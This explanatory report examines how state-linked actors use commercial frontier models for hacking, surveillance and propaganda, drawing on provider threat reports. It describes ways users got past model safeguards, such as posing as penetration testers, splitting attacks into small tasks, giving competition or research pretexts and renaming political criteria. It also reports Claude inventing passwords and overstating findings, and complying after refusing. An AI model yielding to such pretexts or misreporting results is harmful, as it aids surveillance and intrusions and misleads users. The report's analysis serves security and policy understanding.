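# Why capable state actors use commercial frontier models, and what access controls achieve

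## Frontier models, state users and how their use comes to light

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Many of the leading ones in 2026 come from three American companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), and almost anyone can open an account. Users include police officers, spies and their contractors, some in countries the companies refuse to serve.

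It seems odd at first that capable state actors use commercial frontier models. Anyone who uses a company's model over the internet leaves a record of the work on the company's computers. When the user is a Chinese or Russian state actor, that record is held in a rival country by a company that shares what it finds with the authorities. China, at least, also has strong models of its own.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the clearest example. A person with links to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns to harass dissidents and sway opinion abroad. According to those reports, 300 people in one province worked on such campaigns, and teams there had tried two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own machines. In mid-October 2025 the same person asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign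 against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the person asked it to polish a report on that campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

There are three usual explanations for why capable state actors use American commercial models. The models may do the job better, they may be easier to get and use, or working through someone else's service may help hide who is behind the work. Which explanation is right matters for policy, because companies and governments put a good deal of effort into keeping these users out, and that effort is useful only to the extent that losing access sets the users back. Blocking a police bureau achieves little if it can switch to its own model the same afternoon.

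### Services, open weights and agents

The provider of a commercial model keeps it on its own computers and sells access through an app, a subscription or an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests that the provider bills for. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the model's files, so anyone with enough hardware can run it without asking. The DeepSeek and Qwen models in the police reports are open-weight. A model that users run on hardware they control is self-hosted, and its maker learns nothing about what they do with it.

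The provider of a commercial service can read requests, refuse them and close the account, while the maker of an open-weight model can do none of this once its files are released. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case involving both kinds of model. A consultant, probably in Bamako, used Claude to write the software for a phone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The finished platform ran on the client's premises with local models. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped the design work but did not shut down the platform.

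An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps with software tools and little human direction. While a chatbot writes a command for a person to copy, an agent runs the command, reads the result and decides what to try next, sometimes for days. Agents leave fuller records because each step goes back through the model. The program that runs an agent and the model inside it can come from different companies. For example, people also use Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program for writing software, with DeepSeek's models, so somebody reported to have "used Claude Code" may not have used an Anthropic model.

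### Four kinds of access control

An access control is any measure that limits who can use a model, from where, for what, or on what hardware. Providers run most of these controls, but governments set the limits on hardware.

Anthropic does not serve China, Russia or Iran, and OpenAI does not allow access from China. To enforce a regional ban, a provider can check only where a connection appears to come from and details such as the phone number on the account. The Iranian propaganda workers in Anthropic's report got past its ban with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which send a user's traffic through another country.

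In an identity check, which banks call "know your customer" (KYC), the provider asks who the user is. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when an account shows signs of unauthorised resale or of use from a blocked country, and it bans accounts that fail. Trusted access programmes are stricter and give a particular capability only to vetted users. Anthropic now argues that such programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

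Safeguards act on what the user asks for. Some are refusals trained into the model, like ChatGPT's refusal to plan the Takaichi campaign. Others are classifiers, separate filters that scan the traffic and block certain content whoever sends it. Making requests look like ordinary work helps a user get past safeguards in a way that a false passport doesn't. Anthropic caught a Russian buyer of military and civilian goods whose requests were for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which a filter could not easily flag one at a time. Limits on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, are mostly safeguards too, since the provider has to recognise copying from the pattern of requests.

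Governments use compute controls, which are laws on the sale or remote use of advanced AI chips, to limit what hardware a user has or can rent. They are the only one of the four controls that directly affects self-hosted models. The other three depend on the user's location, identity and purpose, which a provider can check only for people who try to use its service.

### How close to the state

"State-linked" is a loose term, and it covers people with very different relations to a government.

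State use is most direct when a state body uses the model itself. Anthropic describes a Chinese municipal cyber police unit that monitored online opinion with Claude Code, and a local state security bureau that wrote a manual on how it used Claude, including a prompt telling the model to play an intelligence analyst. Use by a contractor is less direct. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one group of accounts that probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients.

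Aligned groups have targets and methods that fit a state's interests, but nobody has established who gives them orders. The second group of accounts in the same OpenAI report is an example. Its users wrote in the vocabulary of Chinese public security, and one called its own social media accounts a "water army", the common Chinese term for massed commenters, but OpenAI could not say which institution the users belonged to.

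The users with the weakest ties to a state are freelancers who hope for state money or say they have it. A small Russian team used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones and claimed to have funding from the Ministry of Defence and two state technology funds. Anthropic could not verify the claim and judged that the team was not a state entity. Of the nine accounts Anthropic tied to the team, eight were used only for ordinary freelance work.

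Some cases fit none of these categories neatly. Anthropic calls one hacking programme in Changsha an espionage operation, and the programme's collection of foreign military material matched state priorities. But two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job at a security company, and all of the group's hands-on break-ins targeted victims inside China. The operators could have been trainees working for the state or students building a portfolio. Providers' labels can also understate a state's role. Anthropic describes an Iranian body under the culture ministry as "state-aligned", though most people would call it part of the state.

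Attribution is the judgement about who is behind an activity. As in intelligence analysis, it often comes with a confidence level of low, medium (or moderate) or high, which describes how good the evidence is, and even high confidence is not certainty. Anthropic has high confidence that two Iranian surveillance units were associated with paramilitary domestic security bodies, medium confidence that a contractor ran a Chinese operation that wrote briefings on dissidents for officials, and low confidence that the people who tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria were contractors for Chinese state security. It gives no level for many other cases. In one, which involved a specification for an anti-torpedo weapon, it thought the user was associated with a Chinese arms manufacturer but could not name a specific entity.

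The evidence is often mundane. OpenAI placed one group in mainland China because its members wrote in simplified characters and kept mainland office hours while claiming to work for a company in Hong Kong, where traditional characters are the norm. The Iranian users named their institutions in conversation with Claude and left official footers on their documents. Sometimes an attribution depends on one made by someone else. Anthropic found its main Russian espionage case consistent with public reporting on a hacking group called Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). Attributing the case to the SVR therefore requires both links to be correct.

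Sophistication has also become a much weaker clue that a state is behind an operation. Otto (2026) points out in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that investigators have relied on this clue for decades. Anthropic now considers it unreliable because it has watched a lone activist and a state espionage operator run campaigns of similar breadth with the same sort of AI help.

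### How a case becomes known

Most of the published cases start with a provider's own logs. Automated systems flag suspicious traffic, and investigators then read the conversations and look for other accounts with the same habits or connections. Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report, seven came to light through its own detection and investigations. A provider can catch a propaganda campaign while the operators are still drafting it, whereas a social media company usually sees the campaign after the posts are up. But Anthropic had to rely on open sources and other companies to learn what happened after the text left Claude.

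The remaining two influence cases began with tips. Researchers at INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, who track Russian operations in Africa, told Anthropic about an account in the Central African Republic that supplied a radio station with pro-Russian material. OpenAI told Anthropic about a Kenyan operator who had already been a problem on ChatGPT. The Kenyan case involved domestic politics and showed no sign of government involvement.

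A third way such use comes to light is through the attackers' own mistakes. Researchers at the security company Hunt.io, in *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026), followed the network fingerprint of known malware to a Hong Kong server with an open directory. It held 2,431 files, including attack scripts, stolen data and the AI tools' logs. They report that Claude Code carried out the commands and a DeepSeek model supplied the reasoning. If that is right, Anthropic may have held little or no record of a campaign that ran on its software. The researchers attributed the campaign to suspected Chinese operators because of the Chinese-language notes, the Hong Kong hosting and the choice of targets, but declined to name a group. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes a similar find,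 a single exposed server from which one operator had run 66 AI-driven intrusions in sixteen days.

The fourth source is victims, who call in incident responders after a break-in. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes one such case, although the suspected motive was money. Investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, started from a breached cloud system and reconstructed a set of agents that had compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines Mandiant's cases with findings from Gemini and the group's own research, so Google can sometimes study AI misuse with evidence from both the victim's systems and the model.

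In one unusual case, Anthropic says that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Those customers included a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who was examining surveillance footage of one person, and engineers building a case system for a Chinese police bureau. These users had picked a Chinese service and, as far as anyone can tell, did not know that an American company was receiving their data. If anything, they are a small, accidental sample of the state users who did not choose an American model.

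### What the published cases leave out

A provider can see only what happens on its own platform. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the people OpenAI caught were increasingly using several models for one job, so each company sees only part of the activity.

Published reports give an even narrower view, because a company can report only what it detects and chooses which cases to include. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Martin observed that the report gives no broader figures on the scale of the misuse Anthropic detects. The closest it comes to a denominator is in the biology chapter, which describes a review of one month of use that Anthropic linked to institutions of hostile states. Anthropic counted about 35 research projects, most of them everyday civilian work, though some could also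 be turned to harmful ends. This was a single review of one field, but a reader who knew only the case studies would probably have expected worse.

Providers are also more likely to catch careless users, such as those who name their employer to the chatbot, and a well-disciplined service may be missing from the record altogether. Self-hosted use rarely appears there either. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, wrote that reports like OpenAI's gave only a brief window into attackers' use of AI, because attackers would be running their models locally by the next year. He seems about half right. The Chinese police reports do describe local models, and Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*, describes China-linked hackers who run AI on their victims' cloud systems, which limits what outsiders can monitor. But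 American providers still had plenty to report in 2026. Their reports can't show what share of state AI work runs on American models, because they rarely include work that runs elsewhere.

The companies also have something to gain from these stories. OpenAI needs data centres, and its June 2026 report describes a Chinese campaign against American data centres as an attack on "democratic AI", though it concedes that most of the posts got little or no engagement. Anthropic accuses seven competing Chinese labs of copying Claude. It also reports that one of them gave up on Anthropic's newest public model because the safeguards were too good. That may well be true, but it also promotes the model. Security vendors such as Hunt.io also have products to sell.

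That is a reason to read the reports with care, but hardly a reason to dismiss them. Misuse stories also embarrass the provider. Anthropic admits that in one Chinese surveillance case Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Outside evidence supports parts of other cases. For example, OpenAI's investigators found small numbers of posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot using the anti-Takaichi hashtag from the police reports, though OpenAI also says it can neither prove nor disprove everything the user claimed. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, defended the reports in a post that Martin quotes. He argued that the public knows about these operations only because Anthropic looked, and that companies will stop sharing their findings unless somebody rewards or requires it. He works for a provider himself, but he seems right, because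 without evidence from interested parties there would mostly be no evidence on this subject.

### Tasks and motives

Investigators can often use logs to reconstruct a day's work in detail, because users have to describe the job, paste in the documents and correct the result to get help from a model. But users rarely have to explain why they chose that model. In June 2026, OpenAI remarked on the irony of Chinese operators using American AI to attack American AI, but wrote that it was "not in a position to determine what drove this choice".

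Sometimes the motive is known. Anthropic reports that employees of the Chinese lab Zhipu moved to an older Claude model and to a rival American one specifically because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. More often the motive has to be inferred from behaviour, such as which jobs a user gives to which model, or whether a banned user works to regain access. One reseller whose customers included virologists at military institutions regained access to Claude within days of a ban. This is decent evidence that someone valued the access, but it gives little indication of whether they valued it for quality or for convenience.

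The logs also do not show what the same user would have managed without the service, which is the comparison that matters most for policy. The Takaichi case comes closer than most to showing this. Its record contains a refusal and, about two weeks later, a report on a finished launch, but it does not indicate which model, if any, was used for the planning in between.

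## Hacking operations run with commercial models

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed the accounts of five state-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. It was the first public disclosure of its kind. The groups had used OpenAI's models to translate technical papers, fix scripts, research targets and draft phishing emails. The Russian group had also used them to read up on satellite communications and radar. OpenAI judged that its models had helped the groups only a little beyond what they could already do with public tools.

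People still did the actual hacking in those cases. A year and a half later, Anthropic caught a group that had used Claude to do most of the hacking.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and labelled GTG-1002. (GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's term for people it has seen abusing AI.) The operators targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

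An operator entered a target. A program the group had built around Claude Code then split the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude, so each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences, which is legitimate work that involves many of the same steps. Claude mapped the target's network, searched it for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, it tried stolen passwords on other systems, copied databases and sorted the contents by value to an intelligence service. It also kept notes detailed enough for another operator to take over the attack, and Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access on to other teams.

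People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to breaking in and the final choice of what to steal. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the volume and timing of requests, so the figure presumably leaves out the time people spent building the program.

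Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins, though it says the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to spend time checking every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

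Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its report does not give the evidence. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic called the same campaign "suspected state-sponsored". The difference may just be looser wording, but outsiders can't check either version. The choice of targets and the handover to other teams fit an intelligence service better than a criminal gang, which would normally try to make money from a break-in.

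### The objections to GTG-1002

Many security researchers were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that let defenders check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. Without them, hardly anyone outside Anthropic could confirm its account. An error also hurt the announcement's credibility: it first gave a speed of thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic soon corrected to several per second.

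Critics also said that the tools were familiar and the success rate was low. Anthropic concedes that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools for penetration testing, in which companies pay people to break into their systems and report security flaws. But Anthropic's main claim was that Claude ran these tools with little help, and the use of familiar tools doesn't contradict that. The low success rate is harder to interpret because nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same 30 targets.

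Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to follow instructions so well when the same models frustrate everyone else. The invented passwords suggest he was partly right.

The most serious objection was that the evidence was thin, and later cases have partly addressed it. Anthropic's 2026 report includes indicators of compromise for several operations. Researchers at Hunt.io and VULONE have also read logs of AI-run intrusions that they found on the attackers' own exposed servers, including logs from the campaign that paired Claude Code with a DeepSeek model. This evidence makes it hard to doubt that agents can run much of an intrusion. It does not confirm anything about GTG-1002 in particular, and Anthropic is still the only source for the 80 to 90% figure and the number of victims.

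### GTG-20006, the Russian case

Anthropic gives much more detail about GTG-20006, the group it connects with Midnight Blizzard. As evidence for the connection, it cites an operator who speaks Russian, and methods and targets that fit Russian state espionage. The targets are fairly persuasive evidence, because a criminal gang might steal a drone company's software but would be less likely to also collect the correspondence of diplomats and military institutes.

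Anthropic counted more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies. The count must be loose, since the group scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone. The group took a recurring interest in drones. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone parts. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart, learning the product's design, its suppliers and details of an unannounced model.

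The group attacked some targets indirectly, by breaking into at least three companies that run guest wifi in hotels and using this access to steer guests towards malware for their phones and laptops. It was particularly interested in guests with ties to Ukraine, such as officials and drone manufacturers. Microsoft had published a report on the same method in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch. That report independently supports the account of the hotel attacks, but only Anthropic could see what Claude contributed to them.

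The group used AI at every stage. Agents researched targets, set up the websites and servers for phishing, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. They also carried out parts of the break-ins and organised the stolen data. The human operator intervened mainly to adjust the instructions when a workflow needed refining.

The most unusual part was how GTG-20006 maintained its malware. Normally, when security companies learn to recognise a hacking tool, its owners have to build a new one, which takes time and money. GTG-20006 had agents that checked whether security products could detect its tools and rebuilt any detected tool until it passed. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back onto defenders, "at least in theory". That caveat is warranted, because the case study gives no figures on how often or for how long the rebuilt malware evaded detection.

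The group stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority, along with registry data on more than half a million companies, and targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

It is much less clear how many of these results depended on Claude. Anthropic has stronger evidence that Claude saved the operators labour than that they needed it to reach these victims. If the operators do belong to Midnight Blizzard, they already knew how to conduct espionage. The US government blames that group for the 2020 SolarWinds break-in, which reached several of its departments before any of these models existed.

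### GTG-10007, the Changsha case

The operators of GTG-10007, the Changsha programme whose members included two undergraduates, seem to have had much less experience. The student who was looking for a job had already interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and hoped to do offensive hacking for another, QiAnXin. According to Anthropic, the group targeted about fifty organisations in fields such as education, energy, healthcare, finance and government.

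The group's main project was to find zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker. Finding one usually takes years of practice, and a good zero-day is valuable because no fix exists. The group set up agents that examined the software inside security products and network equipment, guessed where a flaw might be, wrote code to exploit it and tested the code on a copy in the lab. If a test failed, the agents revised and retested the code. One of these agent workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

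Some of these possible flaws may not be real, since models also report false ones. The operators confirmed several previously unknown flaws in one major security product by testing it in their own lab. They also developed working exploits for several families of network and security equipment, and tried to use exploits against such equipment at government organisations abroad.

Other agents did intelligence work. Thirteen of them ran on a schedule and collected public material such as American military publications and contract notices. A separate system summarised and scored this material, then sent it to a portal for distribution. The operators spent most of their time on development and on reading the agents' output. They were more directly involved in some intrusions, for example when the agents had found a way in.

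The confirmed break-ins were less impressive than the research. The group copied hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education technology company, reached a retailer's live systems, and obtained names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. The agency break-in seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that all the hands-on work was against victims in China. Perhaps the automated workflows collected those records with little human involvement.

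The published evidence doesn't tie the group very firmly to the Chinese state. The collected material matched state priorities, but Anthropic doesn't name an agency, a contract or a payment. The portal is probably the best sign of a customer, because people rarely build a system to distribute reports unless they expect someone to read them. But a student might also build one for a portfolio, and a spy agency would have little obvious use for a Chinese retailer's systems.

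A middle possibility is that the group worked for a contractor, or hoped to. Files leaked in 2024 from the Chinese company i-Soon showed that police and intelligence agencies buy hacking services from private firms, so the state could buy work like this. It seems reasonable to treat GTG-10007 as a possible supplier to the state, and as weaker evidence than GTG-20006 of what state services do.

### North Korean use

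Recorded cases show North Korean hackers using commercial models to steal both money and secrets. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described UNC1069, a group that steals cryptocurrency. (Google gives a "UNC" number to activity it has not yet sorted into an established group.) UNC1069 used Gemini to research how cryptocurrency works and where wallet software keeps its data, and then tried to write code to steal it. It also had Gemini write excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings, which would help a hacker who speaks no Spanish keep up a friendship with a Spanish-speaking victim.

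Another North Korean group, UNC4899, used Gemini to write code and research exploits. Google thought the group was probably preparing to attack web browsers and the devices that connect company networks to the internet.

UNC2970's work is closer to traditional espionage. Its members pose as recruiters to reach people in the defence industry. Google Threat Intelligence Group found them using Gemini to look up defence and security companies, specific technical jobs and their salaries, all of which an honest recruiter would also look up.

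By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had reported larger-scale use by APT45, another North Korean group, which sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check exploits for them. Google's analysts thought the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. This is a stronger claim of uplift than they made for most other groups, but it concerns the number of exploits, and the flaws were already public.

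### How Google's assessment changed

Google's reports are useful for following the trend because the same team has reported on the question every few months. The first, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), described the hackers' attempts to get round Gemini's safeguards as basic. The users included state groups from more than 20 countries, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, but Google saw no sign that they had developed new capabilities. In a passage that Computer Weekly quoted, the team wrote that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". It compared the models to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, ready-made toolkits that skilled hackers already use to save time.

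In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced a new phase in which malware queries a model while it runs. The main state example was APT28, a group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence. It attacked Ukrainian targets with malware that queried a model for commands to gather documents and information about the computer. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a model in a live operation.

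The malware used Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, through the American hosting platform Hugging Face, probably with stolen credentials. So a Russian state group used neither a Russian model nor a leading American one. The commands it generated were short and simple, and any competent programmer could have written them into the malware beforehand. The technique was new, but it seems unlikely to have given APT28 an ability it lacked.

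The same edition reports that Gemini refused to help a China-linked hacker find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into, but gave useful advice after the hacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. An Iranian group known as MuddyWater tried similar stories about university projects. The group also pasted in a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

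In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group called models "essential tools" for government-backed hackers doing technical research, choosing targets and writing phishing messages, but it had not seen any of these hackers achieve a breakthrough. One Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and research techniques, although Gemini refused to help it create prohibited tools. Another Chinese group, APT31, used Gemini to analyse test results and plan further tests against specific American targets.

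By then, Google also had better evidence that this research led to attacks. A group it could not attribute used Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses and login details. Soon after, the group sent phishing emails to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

The tone of reporting changed in May 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group described "industrial-scale" use. A suspected Chinese group had used two agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform, and the agents could switch between tools as they learned about the target. In a separate criminal case, Google had high confidence that AI had helped find and exploit a zero-day, the first such case its analysts had identified. The most common use was still the research and troubleshooting that ordinary users do.

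By September, Google's chief analyst John Hultquist thought it safe to assume that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). In November, Google described exploit_agent, a system its analysts had found on an exposed server. When the maker of a popular web application releases a fix, exploit_agent compares the old and new code to find the flaw, then writes an attack and launches it. Google said this happened "without a human in the loop for the first time" (Markovic 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*).

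That claim sounds similar to Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 a year earlier, but the operators of GTG-1002 still had to approve each break-in. It is also narrower than the headline of Otto (2026), *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Somebody still had to build the system, connect it to the models and start it. The stolen data suggested that the hackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education sites.

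Exploit_agent may have nothing to do with a state. The comments in its code are in Russian, but Google did not name a group or government. In the same report, Google said that suspected Chinese espionage groups were among those trying out open-source attack frameworks, and that one China-linked group was building its own, probably for spying. As of November 2026, Google's most autonomous case was not a confirmed state operation, and its confirmed state cases involved more human direction.

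### Old methods at greater speed

Over nearly two years, Google's view of how much hackers can delegate has changed a great deal, and much more than its view of the attacks themselves. In its November 2026 report, Google still wrote that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", and gave stolen passwords and unpatched systems as examples. Its concern was the speed and scale at which agents could exploit these weaknesses.

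The other cases fit this description well. GTG-1002 used standard testing tools, and GTG-20006 relied heavily on phishing and stolen logins. Both groups benefited mainly from a few people being able to do many things at once. GTG-1002's program kept a separate record for each target so that it could attack several in parallel, and the Changsha group had a lead agent that assigned jobs to many other agents.

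Speed also matters. After a company publishes a fix, customers remain exposed until they install it, so an attacker who needs hours rather than weeks to write an exploit will find more of them still vulnerable.

The Changsha zero-days are the main exception, since an unknown flaw gives an attacker something that no public tool offers. Zero-day use also appears to be rising more widely. According to Otto, Google counted 22 zero-days in use in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and a monthly average of eight in 2025. The count covers all attackers and doesn't show how many of the flaws AI found, so it can't be used to measure how much states have gained from AI.

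Speed has drawbacks too. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written many of them. Markovic reports that Google's analysts also found that agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", because they leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to detect. A spy who wants to stay in a ministry's network for years may prefer to work slowly, at least until agents become harder to detect, which Google expects to happen.

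The benefit depends heavily on the user. An established service like Midnight Blizzard already knows how to break into a ministry, so the model mostly saves it time and staff. If it lost access, it could partly compensate by assigning more people. The students in Changsha had no such staff to draw on, and the model may well have supplied skills that would otherwise have taken them years to learn.

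## Surveillance, propaganda and weapons work

Outside hacking, most of the state use that Anthropic and OpenAI have documented is ordinary office and engineering work. Police officers ask for help with reports, editors ask for captions and headlines, and programmers ask for code. This is true even in fields whose products could kill people. The weapons cases include many proposals and briefings, and biology researchers at state institutes used Claude to draft grant applications.

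These users usually gained help with work that an office would otherwise give to an analyst, a translator, an editor or a software engineer. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, similarly says that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but has not fundamentally changed whom governments target.

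### Analysts and translators

Chinese officials use the term "stability maintenance" for suppressing unrest and dissent. Anthropic describes three operations of this kind, all linked to municipal police or state security. The cyber police unit that monitored online opinion with Claude Code also used it to query a government surveillance database and to send supervisors daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. The local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents and human rights groups abroad. The bureau also asked about upcoming events, including the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic considers these questions the most serious part of the case because they look like scouting before an operation, though Anthropic does not report that one followed.

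A user at a police academy asked for a weekly stability maintenance report, and Claude refused. After some more prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens and sorted them by how the police should handle them. The options included blocking their petitions to the authorities, summoning them for a coercive interview and monitoring their movements and messages. The refusal therefore delayed the user only a little. Anthropic mentions no refusals in the other two operations.

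Another Chinese operation compiled dossiers on religious figures, including Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. One operator ran four lines of work at once. Claude read sources in several languages and filled in Chinese templates that included a request for "grab handles", a party term for leverage over a person. Anthropic says that the unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. That would be the largest staff reduction in any of these cases, but the detailed account of the case gives no earlier headcount, so it is hard to tell how much of the cut was due to AI. The account also mentions no refusals.

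The contractor that wrote briefings on dissidents for Chinese officials had an even more routine system. Each day, it took in 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles, scored them for political sensitivity and rewrote them in official language, with "Taiwan authorities" in place of "Taiwan government". Anthropic saw no novel capabilities in the case and thought it was unusual only because the model had become part of a bureaucracy.

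None of this seems to require an American model, since good open-weight models can summarise news and fill in templates. These users had chosen an American model, unlike the Chinese police engineers whose requests another company forwarded to Claude without their knowledge. The police reports that OpenAI saw describe teams that used AI systematically for monitoring, profiling, translation and internal documents, mostly with models on their own machines. If Anthropic's bans delayed the Chinese offices, the delay was probably the time they needed to move their prompts and templates to another model. The state security bureau's manual on its own workflow would make that easier.

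The attempt to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria was more demanding. The Chinese government regards some Uyghur units in the new Syrian army as terrorists, and the operator wanted sources with access to them but spoke no Arabic. Other software had already copied messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned these into Chinese-language profiles of people who might be open to an approach, for example because they were short of money. It then drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated replies as they came in, and took the role of an Arabic-speaking expert to check whether the deception was convincing. Some targets had relatives in Xinjiang whom the Chinese police could pressure.

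Claude declined to help with covert interrogation or to create fake personas on a large scale, but it gave the operator enough help to keep up the outreach for several days. Anthropic reports offers of payment and doesn't say whether anyone accepted.

How much this help mattered depends on who the operator was, and Anthropic has only low confidence that it was a contractor for state security. A large intelligence service can assign an Arabic speaker to the job, while a small contractor may not have one. The ban took away Claude's help with Arabic, but the operator's collection system was separate from Claude and presumably kept running.

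In the closest but cruder case in OpenAI's reports, users who were probably in China had ChatGPT draft emails inviting American state officials and policy analysts to do paid consulting, much as an intelligence service might approach a potential source. OpenAI could not tell whether the users sent the emails. ChatGPT gave less help to the users who wrote in the vocabulary of Chinese public security and wanted a concept for a system to monitor "key persons" on social media. According to OpenAI, they got about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, with nothing on how to collect it.

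### Editors

Russian state media also used Claude to turn raw material into copy that was ready to publish, and Anthropic banned four accounts for this. One belonged to a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who used Claude to turn Moldovan news and polls into Russian-language articles. The same person spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election in September 2025. An employee of a state-owned outlet used Claude to write captions, tickers and voiceover scripts, some of which went on air.

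In one of these operations, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Anthropic does not know how much of the outlets' output passed through Claude. Professional editors already ran these newsrooms, so the bans probably slowed them without stopping them.

In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created in 2017. The operator also used Claude to write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and to draw up criteria for scoring the staff's articles. The people running the operation did the scoring themselves, then asked Claude to recommend whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the operator gave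 the criteria neutral names and continued. The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants, in order to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

Iran's propaganda bodies used Claude for planning as much as for writing. It drafted operating manuals, ministry documents and plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. It also turned government bulletins into posts in six languages, some of which the operators disguised as the work of independent writers. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, one of the bodies attributed false claims to American research institutes such as RAND and Brookings. Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case. A group in Mashhad had dozens of activists producing content and paid to promote it on more than 100 Iranian channels, and the bans affected neither the activists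 nor the paid promotion.

In one of OpenAI's Russian cases, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Since the same model wrote both tweets at the same time, follower counts probably explain most of the difference in views, rather than the text.

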